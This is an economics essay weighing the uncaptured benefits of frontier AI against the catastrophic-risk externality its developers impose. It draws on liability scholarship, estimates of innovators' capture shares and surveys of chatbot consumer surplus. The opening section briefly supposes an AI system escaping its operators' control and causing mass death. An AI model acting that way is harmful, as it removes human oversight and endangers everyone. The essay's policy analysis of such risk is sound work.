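# Do AI's Benefits to Others Offset the Catastrophic Risk Its Developers Impose?

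## The two side effects of AI development and the argument that they cancel

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their work affects many people who neither own these companies nor buy anything from them. Some of these people benefit. For example, a patient may recover thanks to a drug that researchers found with an AI system, and the system's developer will receive almost none of the value of that recovery. All of them also face the risk that a terrorist group could use an AI system to help build a biological weapon, or that a system could escape its operators' control and cause mass death or even human extinction. Economists and legal scholars disagree about whether governments should weigh the benefits against the risk and leave developers alone if the benefits are larger.

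### Private and social return

An externality is an effect of someone's activity on other people that prices do not reflect. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who otherwise favours free markets, uses a noisy bakery as an example of a harmful externality. The price of the bread covers flour and wages but not the neighbours' lost sleep. A bakery that paid for soundproofing would have to charge more, and customers buy the cheapest bread because a single purchase barely affects the noise.

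A flu shot is a familiar example of a benefit to others. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Production, Consumption, and Externalities* reports that, under some conditions, one person's vaccination prevents as many as 1.5 cases of flu in other people. Those people pay nothing for this protection, while the person vaccinated bears all the expense and discomfort and gets only part of the benefit. Marginal Revolution University's *External Benefits* explains that people therefore get fewer flu shots than would be best for everyone taken together.

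Economists describe both cases as a gap between two kinds of return. The private return on an activity is what the person or firm doing it gains, after their own costs. The social return counts everyone's gains and losses. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, an introduction from the International Monetary Fund, gives pollution as the standard example of an activity whose private return exceeds its social return, so firms produce too much of it. Research is the standard example of the opposite. A firm's discoveries add to general knowledge and other firms profit from them without paying, so firms do too little research. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. By the same logic, governments should subsidise those who benefit others without being paid for it.

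The people involved can sometimes settle the matter themselves. The bakery, for example, can offer its neighbours free bread in return for putting up with the noise. But Helbling notes that such bargains need clear property rights, easy negotiation and no important facts that only one side knows. AI development meets none of these conditions. Eight billion people cannot negotiate with a company, and even specialists disagree widely about how large the danger is.

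A little notation makes the comparison between the two side effects exact. Let B be the total benefit that society can expect from an AI system, and let s be the capture share, the fraction of B that the developer receives. Let p be the probability that the system causes a catastrophe and D the total loss if it does. The loss share, q, is the fraction of D that the developer bears. If the developer spends C on building the system, then:

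Private return = sB − qpD − C

Social return = B − pD − C

Social return minus private return = (1 − s)B − (1 − q)pD

The first term in the last line, (1 − s)B, is the positive spillover, the benefit that the developer does not capture. The second, (1 − q)pD, is the catastrophic-risk externality, the part of the expected loss from an AI catastrophe that falls on people other than the developer. If the two are equal, a developer that considers only its own profit will build a system exactly when society would want it to, at least if the only choice is whether to build.

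### Why developers would take too much risk

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the law professor Gabriel Weil illustrated the standard case with a hypothetical developer that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. He said this is a good bet for the developer but a bad one for the world.

Rough arithmetic supports this. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion and would lose all of it in the catastrophe, its expected loss is one millionth of that, or $1 million. The world's expected loss can be estimated from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will pay for small reductions in risk, per expected death avoided. US regulators use a figure of about $10 million. At that value, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion,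 and one millionth of that is $80 billion, not counting the generations who would never be born. Applying a figure meant for small individual risks to extinction is crude, but it shows how a project can be hugely profitable in expectation and still leave the world worse off.

Courts would close only part of this gap. If an AI system killed a million people, the loss would be $10 trillion by the same measure. As Weil understands it, liability insurance currently covers at most about $10 billion, a thousandth of that loss. A company worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of it, even by selling everything it owned. Courts could not make a developer pay for an extinction, because no one would be left to sue or to hear the case.

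Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that the fear of losing customers gives AI developers some reason to be careful, because a customer harmed by a product can switch to a competitor. Bystanders can't put that pressure on developers, so developers invest too little in care, meaning the money, time and restraint that would lower the probability of a catastrophe.

People who care about humanity's future may still deploy a dangerous system. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), by Katja Grace, describes someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model so far, who thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the dangerous one. This person cares a great deal about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as about their own career. Cancelling the project would badly hurt their career and save only 1% of humanity's future in expectation,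 so they deploy. Customers face a smaller version of the same choice. Someone who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 instead of a human one for $10,000 may well do so even if they believe such systems are slowly taking power away from people, because one purchase adds so little to the problem.

Competition makes restraint look even more pointless. If a rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway, a developer who holds back gives up the profit and barely reduces the danger to the world.

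### The reply from positive externalities

Weil treats the $100 billion that the developer makes as everything the world stands to gain. If the developer captured only half of the benefit, the world's expected gain would be $100 billion, which is more than the expected loss of $80 billion. On these numbers, the bet is good for the world if the developer captures less than about 62% of the benefit. At 2.2%, the share that the economist William Nordhaus estimated for American innovators, the expected gain would be about $2.3 trillion.

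This consideration has entered the policy debate, for example on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), posted there on 21 June 2024, presented a report for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. The report likened AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers, in that they earn the profits while society bears the costs. Three days later, Matthew Barnett commented that something like a tax on AI development could be the answer if AI has large negative externalities and these are "not outweighed by their positive externalities".

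Barnett did not say that the benefits outweigh the harms, and he did not think the main danger came from externalities. Developers may also misjudge the risk, which he called a knowledge problem. Even a company that would bear every consequence itself can act unwisely because it cannot foresee what its systems will do. Unlike wrong incentives, this problem calls for better knowledge of the risk, which a tax on development does not provide by itself.

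A month earlier, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) had made a similar point about externalities. It warned that making developers pay for harm could discourage conduct that brings others more expected benefit than expected harm. According to the paper, this danger is greatest under strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution.

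Of the three, Ramakrishnan makes the objection most fully, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article. He argues that strict liability makes people pay all the costs of an activity even when they don't collect all of its benefits. In one of his examples, a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis and the patient dies. A developer that had to pay for every such death, but earned only a fee from the many patients the chatbot helped, might withdraw the feature. Ramakrishnan thinks this has probably happened with some vaccines, whose makers left the market or produced too little because of exposure to lawsuits. He expects the problem to be worse for general-purpose technologies, because their benefits spread into so many fields that no developer could charge for them all.

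This argument is strong for chatbots and vaccines but weaker for catastrophic risk, and Ramakrishnan does not claim otherwise. He mostly discusses the choice between liability rules, and concludes that AI development urgently needs government regulation before any harm occurs.

Albrecht (2026) makes the same observation about taxes in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. He applies Pigou's rule to a proposed tax on the computing power that AI systems use, and concludes that the right rate could be negative, which would make it a subsidy. Chipmakers get better at their work as they produce more, which makes chips cheaper for later buyers everywhere. Users of a general-purpose technology also invent things with it that its makers never anticipated and cannot charge for. But Albrecht doubts that anyone knows enough to design the subsidy, and he distrusts arguments from externalities in general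 because people can assert an externality in support of almost anything. His case for a negative rate also counts the benefits to others without including any estimate of catastrophic risk.

### The cancellation argument in five premises

Barnett's condition is a single clause. To get from there to the conclusion that catastrophic risk needs no correction, one has to accept all of the following:

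1. Developers capture little of the benefit that AI creates (s is small).
2. Developers bear little of the loss from an AI catastrophe (q is small).
3. The uncaptured benefit and the catastrophic loss can be measured on one scale.
4. Only the sum of the two matters for policy.
5. That sum, (1 − s)B − (1 − q)pD, is positive or near zero.

If the premises hold, catastrophic risk gives governments no reason to tax or restrict AI development, and if the two externalities sum to well above zero, governments have some reason to subsidise it. From here on, "netting" means adding the two externalities together and acting only on the result. Neither Barnett nor Ramakrishnan defends the whole argument.

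**Premise 1** seems true of innovation in general, but Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, writes that AI developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI. The disagreement is partly about whose benefits count as benefits to others. A customer who would have paid $500 for a service but gets it for $20 receives a benefit that the developer does not capture, yet the customer is hardly a bystander. Section 2 discusses which benefits count as spillovers, and section 3 discusses how much of the benefit developers keep.

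Both camps accept **Premise 2**, since without it there would be no externality to cancel. Barnett does object that an existential risk threatens developers along with everyone else, so fully rational and informed developers might have no reason to race. Weil answers that the loss to them is orders of magnitude smaller than the loss to the world. He is plainly right when the risk is one in a million, because at $10 million per life an executive's own expected loss is $10. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, pointed out that many people put the chance of doom from AI development as a whole above 10%, and at odds like that self-preservation ought to matter a good deal. It would make a selfish developer stop at some point, but not where the other eight billion people would want. Liability rules could raise the share of the loss that developers bear, and section 8 considers how far.

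**Premise 3** requires a common measure for things as different as cheaper software and human extinction. Section 6 examines whether an irreversible loss belongs on the same scale as a gain that people could have had later. Section 7 examines whether any gain could compensate people for a risk of extinction.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) objects most strongly to premise 4. Weil accepts that AI development may have positive externalities but denies that they entitle developers to impose risk on others. If a developer can make a system much safer without making it much less useful, the system's benefits, however large, are no reason to let the developer skip the precaution. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, similarly hold that a tax should match the specific harm it addresses. Section 4 identifies the decisions for which the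 two externalities offset each other, and section 8 discusses what that implies for taxes and subsidies.

**Premise 5** depends on the relative size of the two side effects, which is very sensitive to p, the chance of catastrophe. With a capture share of 2.2% and a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, Weil's bet gave the world an expected gain of about $2.3 trillion against an expected loss of $80 billion. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss rises to $8 trillion. Section 5 covers how much risk the benefits could justify.

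## Which benefits count as spillovers

The positive spillover, (1 − s)B, is the part of an AI system's benefit that the developer doesn't capture. It includes benefits that have little in common. Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for an AI assistant that writes software and would have paid $100. Researchers at rival companies study the assistant and build better products of their own, and people who have never heard of it use programs that crash less often. All of these people gain something new. A competitor also has to cut the price of its own assistant, but its customers gain exactly what it loses on their subscriptions, so the price cut adds nothing to B.

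### What paying users keep

The programmer's $80 is consumer surplus, the difference between the most a user would pay and the price. It is not an externality of the sale, because the programmer already took it into account when deciding to buy.

This matters when a sale also puts bystanders at risk. Suppose an hour of an AI agent's work costs $20 to supply, sells for $20, is worth $50 to the customer, and imposes an expected harm of $40 on other people. The customer buys, and society ends up $10 worse off. A government that charged $40 for the risk would stop the sale. If it first subtracted the customer's $30 surplus, it would charge only $10, and the harmful sale would go ahead. The surplus was already the customer's reason to buy, so subtracting it from the charge counts it twice.

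The decision to create a product is different, because future customers have no part in it. Suppose that ten million people would pay up to $1,000 a year for a new AI system, another ten million would pay up to $500, and serving them costs almost nothing. The developer can charge $1,000 and sell to half of them, or charge $500 and sell to all. Either way it earns $10 billion, although the system would be worth $15 billion to its users. If the system costs $12 billion to build, nobody will build it.

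The size of this gap depends on the invention, as Arrow showed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). In his model, an inventor finds a cheaper way to make an existing product and charges competing firms a fee to use it. Say the firms sell translations at their cost of $60, people buy 40 million a year, and each $1 off the price adds a million sales. If the invention cuts the cost to $50, the inventor charges a fee of $10 per translation and collects $400 million a year. The price stays at $60, so the inventor captures the entire benefit, leaving none for buyers.

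If the invention cuts the cost to $10, the most profitable fee is $45. The price drops to $55, the inventor collects about $2 billion, and buyers gain about $210 million that the inventor cannot capture. Another $1 billion in potential benefit is lost because the fee keeps the price well above the $10 cost of a translation. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions.

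### Knowledge that others reuse

In Arrow's calculation, the inventor still keeps about 90% of the gain that people actually receive, but only because Arrow assumed that nobody could copy the invention. Elsewhere in the paper he argues that inventors can never fully own what they discover, a problem economists call non-appropriability. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Any buyer can also pass it on at almost no cost. Using it in a product reveals part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

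Patents let inventors collect payment for only some uses of their discoveries. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might make manufacturers pay for using the metal, but another inventor may also use the discovery by testing chemically related metals. To be paid in full, the discoverer would need a share of whatever the second inventor finds and of whatever others build on that. Arrow therefore expected basic research, which is useful mainly for further research, to be the most likely to go unrewarded.

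Leaks also do some good, because once the knowledge exists, society gains most if everyone can use it for free. A company that keeps its methods secret has a stronger incentive to do research, but fewer people use the results.

Weil applies this reasoning to research on AI safety. Safety ideas are useful to everyone and hard to keep secret, so he expects companies to produce too few of them and suggests prizes and subsidies. Much research on making AI more capable is also widely useful and hard to keep secret, though Weil does not say so. He does mention that if a leading company published details of its model and training data, it could help its rivals catch up, which would push the leaders to move faster and take less care. Reused knowledge may therefore add to the risk as well as to the benefit. Section 4 returns to such races between companies.

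### People who buy nothing, and people who lose

Some people benefit from an AI system without buying it or learning from it, just as a flu shot helps protect the neighbours of the person who gets it. They have no say in whether the developer builds the system or whether a customer uses it, so their gain is an externality of each use as well as of the decision to build the system.

When AI lowers prices, counting clients' savings without subtracting workers' losses overstates the benefit to society. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a job but would have accepted $70, which is what the time is worth in other work. An AI service that costs $5 to run now does the job for $20. The client saves $80, the developer earns $15 and the translator loses $30. Society gains $65, which is the $70 of freed time minus the $5 running cost. Counting only the client's savings and the developer's profit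 would give $95, which is nearly 50% too high. The gain is less than $65 if the translator can't find other work worth $70.

### Business stealing

The loser may also be another AI company. Suppose that a company releases a new model three months before a rival releases a nearly identical one, and that the early release earns it $10 billion in profit. Of this, $2 billion comes from serving people during the three months when no one else could. The other $8 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from the rival and now stay with the company that got there first. Users gain a further $1 billion from having the model early. In billions of dollars:

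Private gain = 10

Social gain = 10 − 8 + 1 = 3

If the company spent $6 billion to get ahead, it made $4 billion and society lost $3 billion. In the notation of section 1, B is 3 and the developer received 10, so the capture share is above 300% and the "positive" spillover is minus $7 billion. The general rule is:

(1 − s)B = gains to users + gains to everyone else − profits lost by rivals

The developer's reward is too small only if users and everyone else gain more than rivals lose.

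Economists call the last term business stealing. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, worked out when it leads too many firms into a market. In their model, each firm decides whether to pay a fixed set-up cost, and the firms that enter then compete. If the products are identical, the effect of one more firm on society is:

Social gain = entrant's profit − (price − cost of one more unit) × sales lost by existing firms

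The entrant considers only its own profit. As long as prices stay above the cost of one more unit and newcomers take sales from existing firms, entry is worth more to the entrant than to society. In one simple version of the model, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and 26 enter one where eight would be best. This excess entry wastes only 7.8% of the value the market could create in the first case and 3.8% in the second. The waste shrinks towards zero as set-up costs fall, provided that competition drives prices down to cost, but frontier AI companies have enormous set-up costs.

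A patent race is an extreme case. The firm that finishes a day before its rival gets the whole patent, while society gets the invention only a day sooner. Firms may then spend as much on winning as the patent is worth. Mankiw and Whinston describe a similar outcome in a market where firms keep prices at the monopoly level and new firms enter until their set-up costs have used up all the profit.

Differences between products have the opposite effect. An entrant that offers something new gives users a benefit that it cannot fully charge for, as with the $12 billion system that nobody built. In a 1976 model by the economist Michael Spence, this effect always outweighs business stealing, so too few products appear. Mankiw and Whinston show that other assumptions about demand reverse the result, so theory alone does not settle which effect is larger. They also find that a market for identical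 products can fall short of the ideal number of firms by at most one. This can happen when no firm enters because even a monopolist could not collect enough of the benefit to cover its costs. The case for rewarding developers more is therefore much stronger for the first system that can do something useful than for the fifth that does it equally well.

A new product can raise other firms' profits. Lensman (2025), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Innovation*, reports research with Rebekah Dix on cancer treatments that combine several drugs. When a company shows that its drug works well with another company's drug, sales of both increase. Lensman and Dix estimate that this benefit to other firms is often larger than the business stolen from them. Seemingly in response, companies are less likely to test combinations that include another firm's drug, and they often wait until that drug has cheap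 generic versions. An AI model could similarly raise the profits of companies that make chips or software that runs on the model.

### Five products and releases

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The company's model Claude worked on it for 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic shared the proof openly, so mathematicians can reuse its steps without paying, and the company gains only if the achievement attracts customers. This makes the proof a very clear case of a knowledge spillover. But Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, and mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard had been working on a computer-checked version since 2024. If they would have finished in a few years, part of society's gain is having the computer-checked proof that much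 earlier, as in a patent race.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. People who use programs built on these libraries benefit without buying anything from Anthropic.

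But some of this benefit only makes up for a harm. Anthropic itself justifies the project by pointing out that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. To the extent that the proofs protect people from attacks that AI made easier, they resemble the bakery's soundproofing. Anyone who counts that protection as a benefit of AI also has to count the attacks as a harm.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Users who would have paid for the model get its whole value as surplus, and other developers can build on it. If the model replaces a rival's paid service, the rival's lost profit reduces the total spillover.

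Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, rated five families of models from 0 to 1 on how closely they resemble public goods. Meta's Llama (0.77) and Alibaba's Qwen (0.63), both downloadable, scored higher than Claude (0.54), Gemini (0.52) and ChatGPT (0.38). The scores are a poor guide to the size of the spillover. One third of each score reflects a model's spare capacity, and another third reflects how freely people can access it. The last third covers externalities, but it combines downloads and academic citations, used as proxies for benefits, with a rating for misuse, bias and environmental harm, so it cannot show how large either the benefits or the harms are.

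With a paid coding assistant, most of the uncaptured benefit probably goes to paying users and their employers. How much of the developer's revenue is taken from rivals depends on what its customers would otherwise have used. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* approached the same problem in 135 American metropolitan areas by estimating how total listening and advertising revenue changed with the number of stations. If a new station mostly attracts people who were already listening to another one, society gains little from it.

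*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines three AI model releases in early 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers use many companies' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its previous model fell, but use of competing models did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly without any obvious loss to other models. Coding apps also used several companies' models side by side.

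This suggests that these releases took little business from rivals, but the evidence is weak. Token use on OpenRouter grew about fivefold in the three months that Fradkin studied, so a rival could have lost many potential customers without its use falling. The data also leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar products directly, and the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was free.

**A three-month lead.** None of the three releases Fradkin studied was a near-copy of a rival's model, so they are weak evidence about the $8 billion in the example above, which depends on whether customers stay with the company that was first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it cost more than twice as much per unit of input text and scored lower on a coding test. Fradkin could not tell why customers stayed. If Claude suited their work better, the difference between the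 models was a real benefit to them, but if they stayed out of habit, a short lead could win a company years of profit that its rival would otherwise have earned.

### Do developers and their customers capture the benefits?

Weil claims that an AI system's developer and customers together capture most of its benefits. Suppose that a system creates $100 of benefit, of which the developer gets $10, its customers get $70 and everyone else gets $20. The $80 that the developer and customers capture together is the right figure for the decision to use the system once it exists, since both sides of each sale weigh their own gains and ignore the risk to bystanders. But the developer alone decides whether to build the system, and it gets only $10. If building the system costs $30, the developer will not build it, even though its customers would gain more than twice that amount.

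Applied to the two together, the claim is plausible for the coding assistant but still false for the published proofs and verified libraries, where most of the people who benefit are not customers.

In his later essay, Weil lists revenue, savings from automation and "competitive advantages from AI capabilities" as gains to developers, businesses that deploy AI and users. A competitive advantage is partly business taken from someone else, so it can motivate a company without benefiting society as much. Where competition is strong, businesses have to pass much of their savings from automation on to customers through lower prices.

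Weil also expects that companies would have very strong reasons to invest in AI even if they had to pay for all the harm it causes. He may well be right, since a small share of an enormous benefit can still be very large. But a company with a strong incentive to invest can still invest less than would be best for society, and the shortfall depends on how much of the benefit the company captures.

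## How much of the value of innovation, and of AI, developers capture

According to the cancellation argument, the benefits of AI that developers don't capture offset the risk of catastrophe. The size of those benefits depends on how much of the value developers keep. Economists have estimated the share of the value of innovation that innovators keep across the American economy. For AI they have only partial evidence, mainly a few companies' financial accounts and surveys of what chatbots are worth to their users.

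### The 2.2% estimate

The 2.2% figure in section 1 comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004), which starts from a simple model of prices and costs. Suppose every firm in an industry makes a product for $100 and competition keeps the price at $100. One firm then finds a way to make it for $90. In the model, the innovator can keep only a fraction of the $10 saving. If that fraction is 7%, the price falls to $90.70, the innovator earns 70 cents per unit, and buyers save $9.30.

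The innovator doesn't keep even the 70 cents for long, because patents expire, rivals imitate the idea or find a way around it, and better products appear. Nordhaus assumed that the innovator's share erodes by 20% a year, which fits the rate at which patent owners stop paying to renew their patents. At that rate, the innovator keeps 2.6% of the saving after five years and less than 1% after ten. Buyers continue to save for as long as the cheaper method is in use.

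Nobody can observe the 7% directly, so Nordhaus inferred it from how profits moved with productivity. In the model, an industry that innovates at a steady pace has this extra profit margin:

Margin = first-year share × productivity growth ÷ (rate of erosion − productivity growth)

If innovators kept much of the value they created, profits would be noticeably higher when productivity was growing quickly. He tested this with official data on all American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Eight versions of the calculation, some using single years and others ten-year averages, produced estimates between 5.9% and 10.4% for the share innovators kept in the first year. He settled on about 7%.

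The last step is to add up all future years, counting distant years for less. Nordhaus used a discount rate of 10% and assumed that the economy grows by 3% a year. The present value of each year's saving then shrinks by about 7% a year, while the innovator's part of it shrinks by about 27%. His paper gives no formula for this step, but a direct calculation is:

Lifetime share ≈ 7% × 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.20) ≈ 1.8%

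His own result is 2.2%, and his estimates range from 1.3% to 3.3%. The difference is too small to matter, since innovators keep about a fiftieth of the total on either figure.

The assumption that profits erode by 20% a year matters less than one might expect, because if they erode faster, innovators must start with a larger share to produce the margins in the data. At 40% a year, the estimates of the first-year share roughly double.

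### Why 2.2% is too low for the capture share

Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return, meaning the return investors could expect from other investments of similar risk. Suppose an invention costs $10 million to develop, including a normal return, and brings its developer $12 million. Its total benefit to society is $100 million. In the notation of section 1, the capture share is 12%. Nordhaus's method subtracts the $10 million from both the developer's $12 million and the $100 million benefit, which gives $2 million out of $90 million, or 2.2%. A company can therefore recover all its research costs and still appear to capture almost nothing.

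This affects the bet from section 1, in which a developer had a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If the $100 billion is profit above a normal return, the world's expected gain is about $2.3 trillion, as calculated in section 1. If it is instead what the developer receives before paying for its research, and this is 12% of the total value, the expected gain is only about $420 billion. That is still about five times the expected loss of $80 billion, but a risk of six in a million would make the bet a bad one.

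The estimate is also an average over the whole economy, so it can't be applied to a single industry. Nordhaus noted that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines, while farmers and makers of farm equipment earned no comparable profits from decades of rapid progress in agriculture. The method also depends on the correlation between profits and measured productivity, which recessions can distort by lowering both. When Nordhaus tried to estimate the rate of erosion from the data instead of assuming it, he got negative numbers, which make no sense, and he blamed the business cycle.

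### Learning from rivals and losing customers to them

Other studies look at individual companies. When one company does research, others learn from it but may also lose customers to it (the business stealing described in section 2). Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close each pair of American companies was in technology and in products. Companies are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in products if they sell in the same industries.

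A maker of car sensors and a maker of medical scanners, for example, might patent similar inventions but share no customers. If the scanner maker becomes more productive when the sensor maker does more research, it has probably learned from that research. If the two firms instead sell rival scanners, and one loses market value when the other does more research, it has probably lost business to its rival.

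Knowledge spillovers are hard to measure, partly because rising demand can lead firms in the same field to do more research and make them look more productive at the same time. To get around this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that knowledge spillovers were much larger than business stealing, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. Smaller firms generated smaller spillovers, because more of them work in technological niches.

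The 2013 study covered 705 firms up to 2001. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended it to 1,985 firms and to 2015. They estimated that an extra dollar of research brought society a return of 58% and the firm 14%, a ratio of about four to one. Spillovers rose temporarily during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004 but otherwise stayed about as large as in the 1980s.

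These are averages across many kinds of firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use very similar technology and sell very similar products, so they should both learn a lot and take a lot of business from one another. The averages are weak evidence about which effect is larger among them.

### Why a ratio of returns is not a capture share

Dividing 14 by 58 gives 24%, but we can't treat this as the share of the benefit that firms capture, because a rate of return may leave out the money that pays back the original cost. Suppose a company spends $100 on a project and gets back $110 a year later, while other people gain $30. The company's return is 10% and society's is 40%, again about four times as high. Yet the company received $110 of the $140 total benefit, or 79%.

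Erosion has the opposite effect. With the same discounting as before, a firm that receives 24% of the benefit in the first year captures about 6% of the total if its share shrinks by 20% a year while the benefit to society lasts.

The estimates also measure the return on the last dollar spent on research, which is the right figure for deciding whether firms should do a little more of it, while the capture share concerns all the value a project creates. Jones and Summers (2020) add in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* that studies of this type largely miss distant and delayed effects, such as products that come from basic research decades later.

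### What a dollar of research is worth to society

Jones and Summers avoided tracing individual spillovers altogether. They imagined that the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. The country saves a year of research spending, which is about 2.7% of national income. But it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so people are about 1.8% poorer in every future year than they would have been. At a discount rate of 5%, this gives:

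Benefit per dollar of research = (0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 ≈ $13.30

The spending includes failed projects, so the result isn't limited to successes. It also doesn't count business stealing as a gain, because profit that one firm takes from another adds nothing to national income.

The simple version assumes that research causes all growth in income per person and pays off immediately. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the figure falls to $4.90. Many new ideas are useful only once someone builds them into machines, and counting that investment as a cost lowers the figure to between $4.00 and $5.30. Other corrections raise it, since official statistics understate improvements in quality and leave out the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers consider $5 conservative and $10 or even $20 plausible. Some progress needs no investment, for example when workers discover a better way to do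 a familiar job. If half of all growth came about this way, the returns would be half as large.

An extra dollar spent on research may achieve less than the average dollar, because researchers may duplicate one another's work or run short of good ideas. Jones and Summers estimate the benefit of an extra dollar at $3.70 to $11.40, depending on what they assume about these effects.

Their averages also provide a check on the capture share. If companies earn only a normal return on their research spending, they receive $1 of every $5 of benefit, or 20%. If the benefit is $20 instead of $5, they receive 5%. Adding the excess profits that Nordhaus found gives a range of about 7% to 22%. This range is approximate, partly because governments pay for some research and don't sell the results.

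If we know the total benefit, B, the share that innovators capture makes little difference, since the uncaptured part is 98% of B if they capture 2% and 78% if they capture 22%. But the share matters a great deal when we estimate B from a company's earnings. A company that receives $10 billion has created $500 billion of benefit if it captures 2%, but only about $45 billion if it captures 22%.

All these estimates come from past growth, so they would not reflect a small chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They can help estimate the first term in the netting formula, (1 − s)B, but not the second.

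### What chatbots are worth to their users

The most direct evidence for AI comes from asking people what they would accept to go without it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American users of AI tools in July 2025 and March 2026, with about 1,500 and 1,900 usable responses. They asked each person whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month in return for one sum, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers worked out how much the tools were worth to the average user from the share of people who accepted each amount.

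The average user would have wanted $98 in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026. With an estimated 115 million American users in 2026, this comes to:

$124.50 × 12 months × 115 million users ≈ $172 billion a year

The corresponding figure for 2025 was $116 billion. Both figures are estimates of consumer surplus, because people who give up a paid service save its price and will take this into account when they answer.

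The typical user places a much lower value on AI. The median, the sum that half of users would accept, was $3.40 in 2025 and $11.40 in 2026. The mean is much higher because a minority of users value the tools very highly. About 12% turned down even $500. Counted at exactly $500 each, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 mean, nearly half. The true mean may be higher, since the survey can't show how much more than $500 these people would require. Regular use was the best predictor of a high value.

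The estimate may also be too high, because nobody had to give up anything and people don't always do what they say they would. People also tend to demand more to part with something they have than they would pay to get it, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the amount they demand is the right measure here because users already have the tools. The estimate could instead be too low, because losing AI for a whole year might be worse than losing it for a month twelve times over.

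The survey asked about giving up every AI tool at once, so it measured the value of having chatbots at all. Someone who would want $200 to go without any of them might give up ChatGPT for almost nothing if they could use Gemini instead. This matters for the cancellation argument because dividing the $172 billion among developers by their number of users wouldn't show how much benefit each one adds. A company that releases a chatbot much like the existing ones adds very little to the total.

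In a third survey in July 2026, the surplus reached $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* The increase since March came from growth in the number of users. The average value per user fell slightly, possibly because newer users value AI less than early ones do.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025. Even if Americans had spent all of it, AI companies would have received only about 11% of the tools' value to American consumers that year. The researchers call this consistent with Nordhaus's result, but their figure is revenue, from which the companies still had to pay for computing power. Nordhaus measured profit above a normal return, which a company that loses money does not have.

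### Where the money goes

Consumers now account for only a small part of spending on AI. Anthropic had revenue of $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. Most of it came from customers who pay by the amount of text the models process, and less came from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). No survey has measured what businesses gain from these services beyond what they pay, so nobody can yet calculate what share of AI's total value developers capture.

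High revenue has not yet brought steady profits. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic returned to an operating loss that quarter. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) that the company had also committed to $895.4 billion in future purchases and leases.

In *Three theses on AI value capture* (May 2026), the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo predict that most of the value will go to the developers' customers and suppliers. One limit on what developers can charge is that a business can switch to another company's AI model by changing a few settings, whereas someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with friends who stay. Another is competition from models that anyone can download. One such model, the Chinese MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens (pieces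 of words) of output, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

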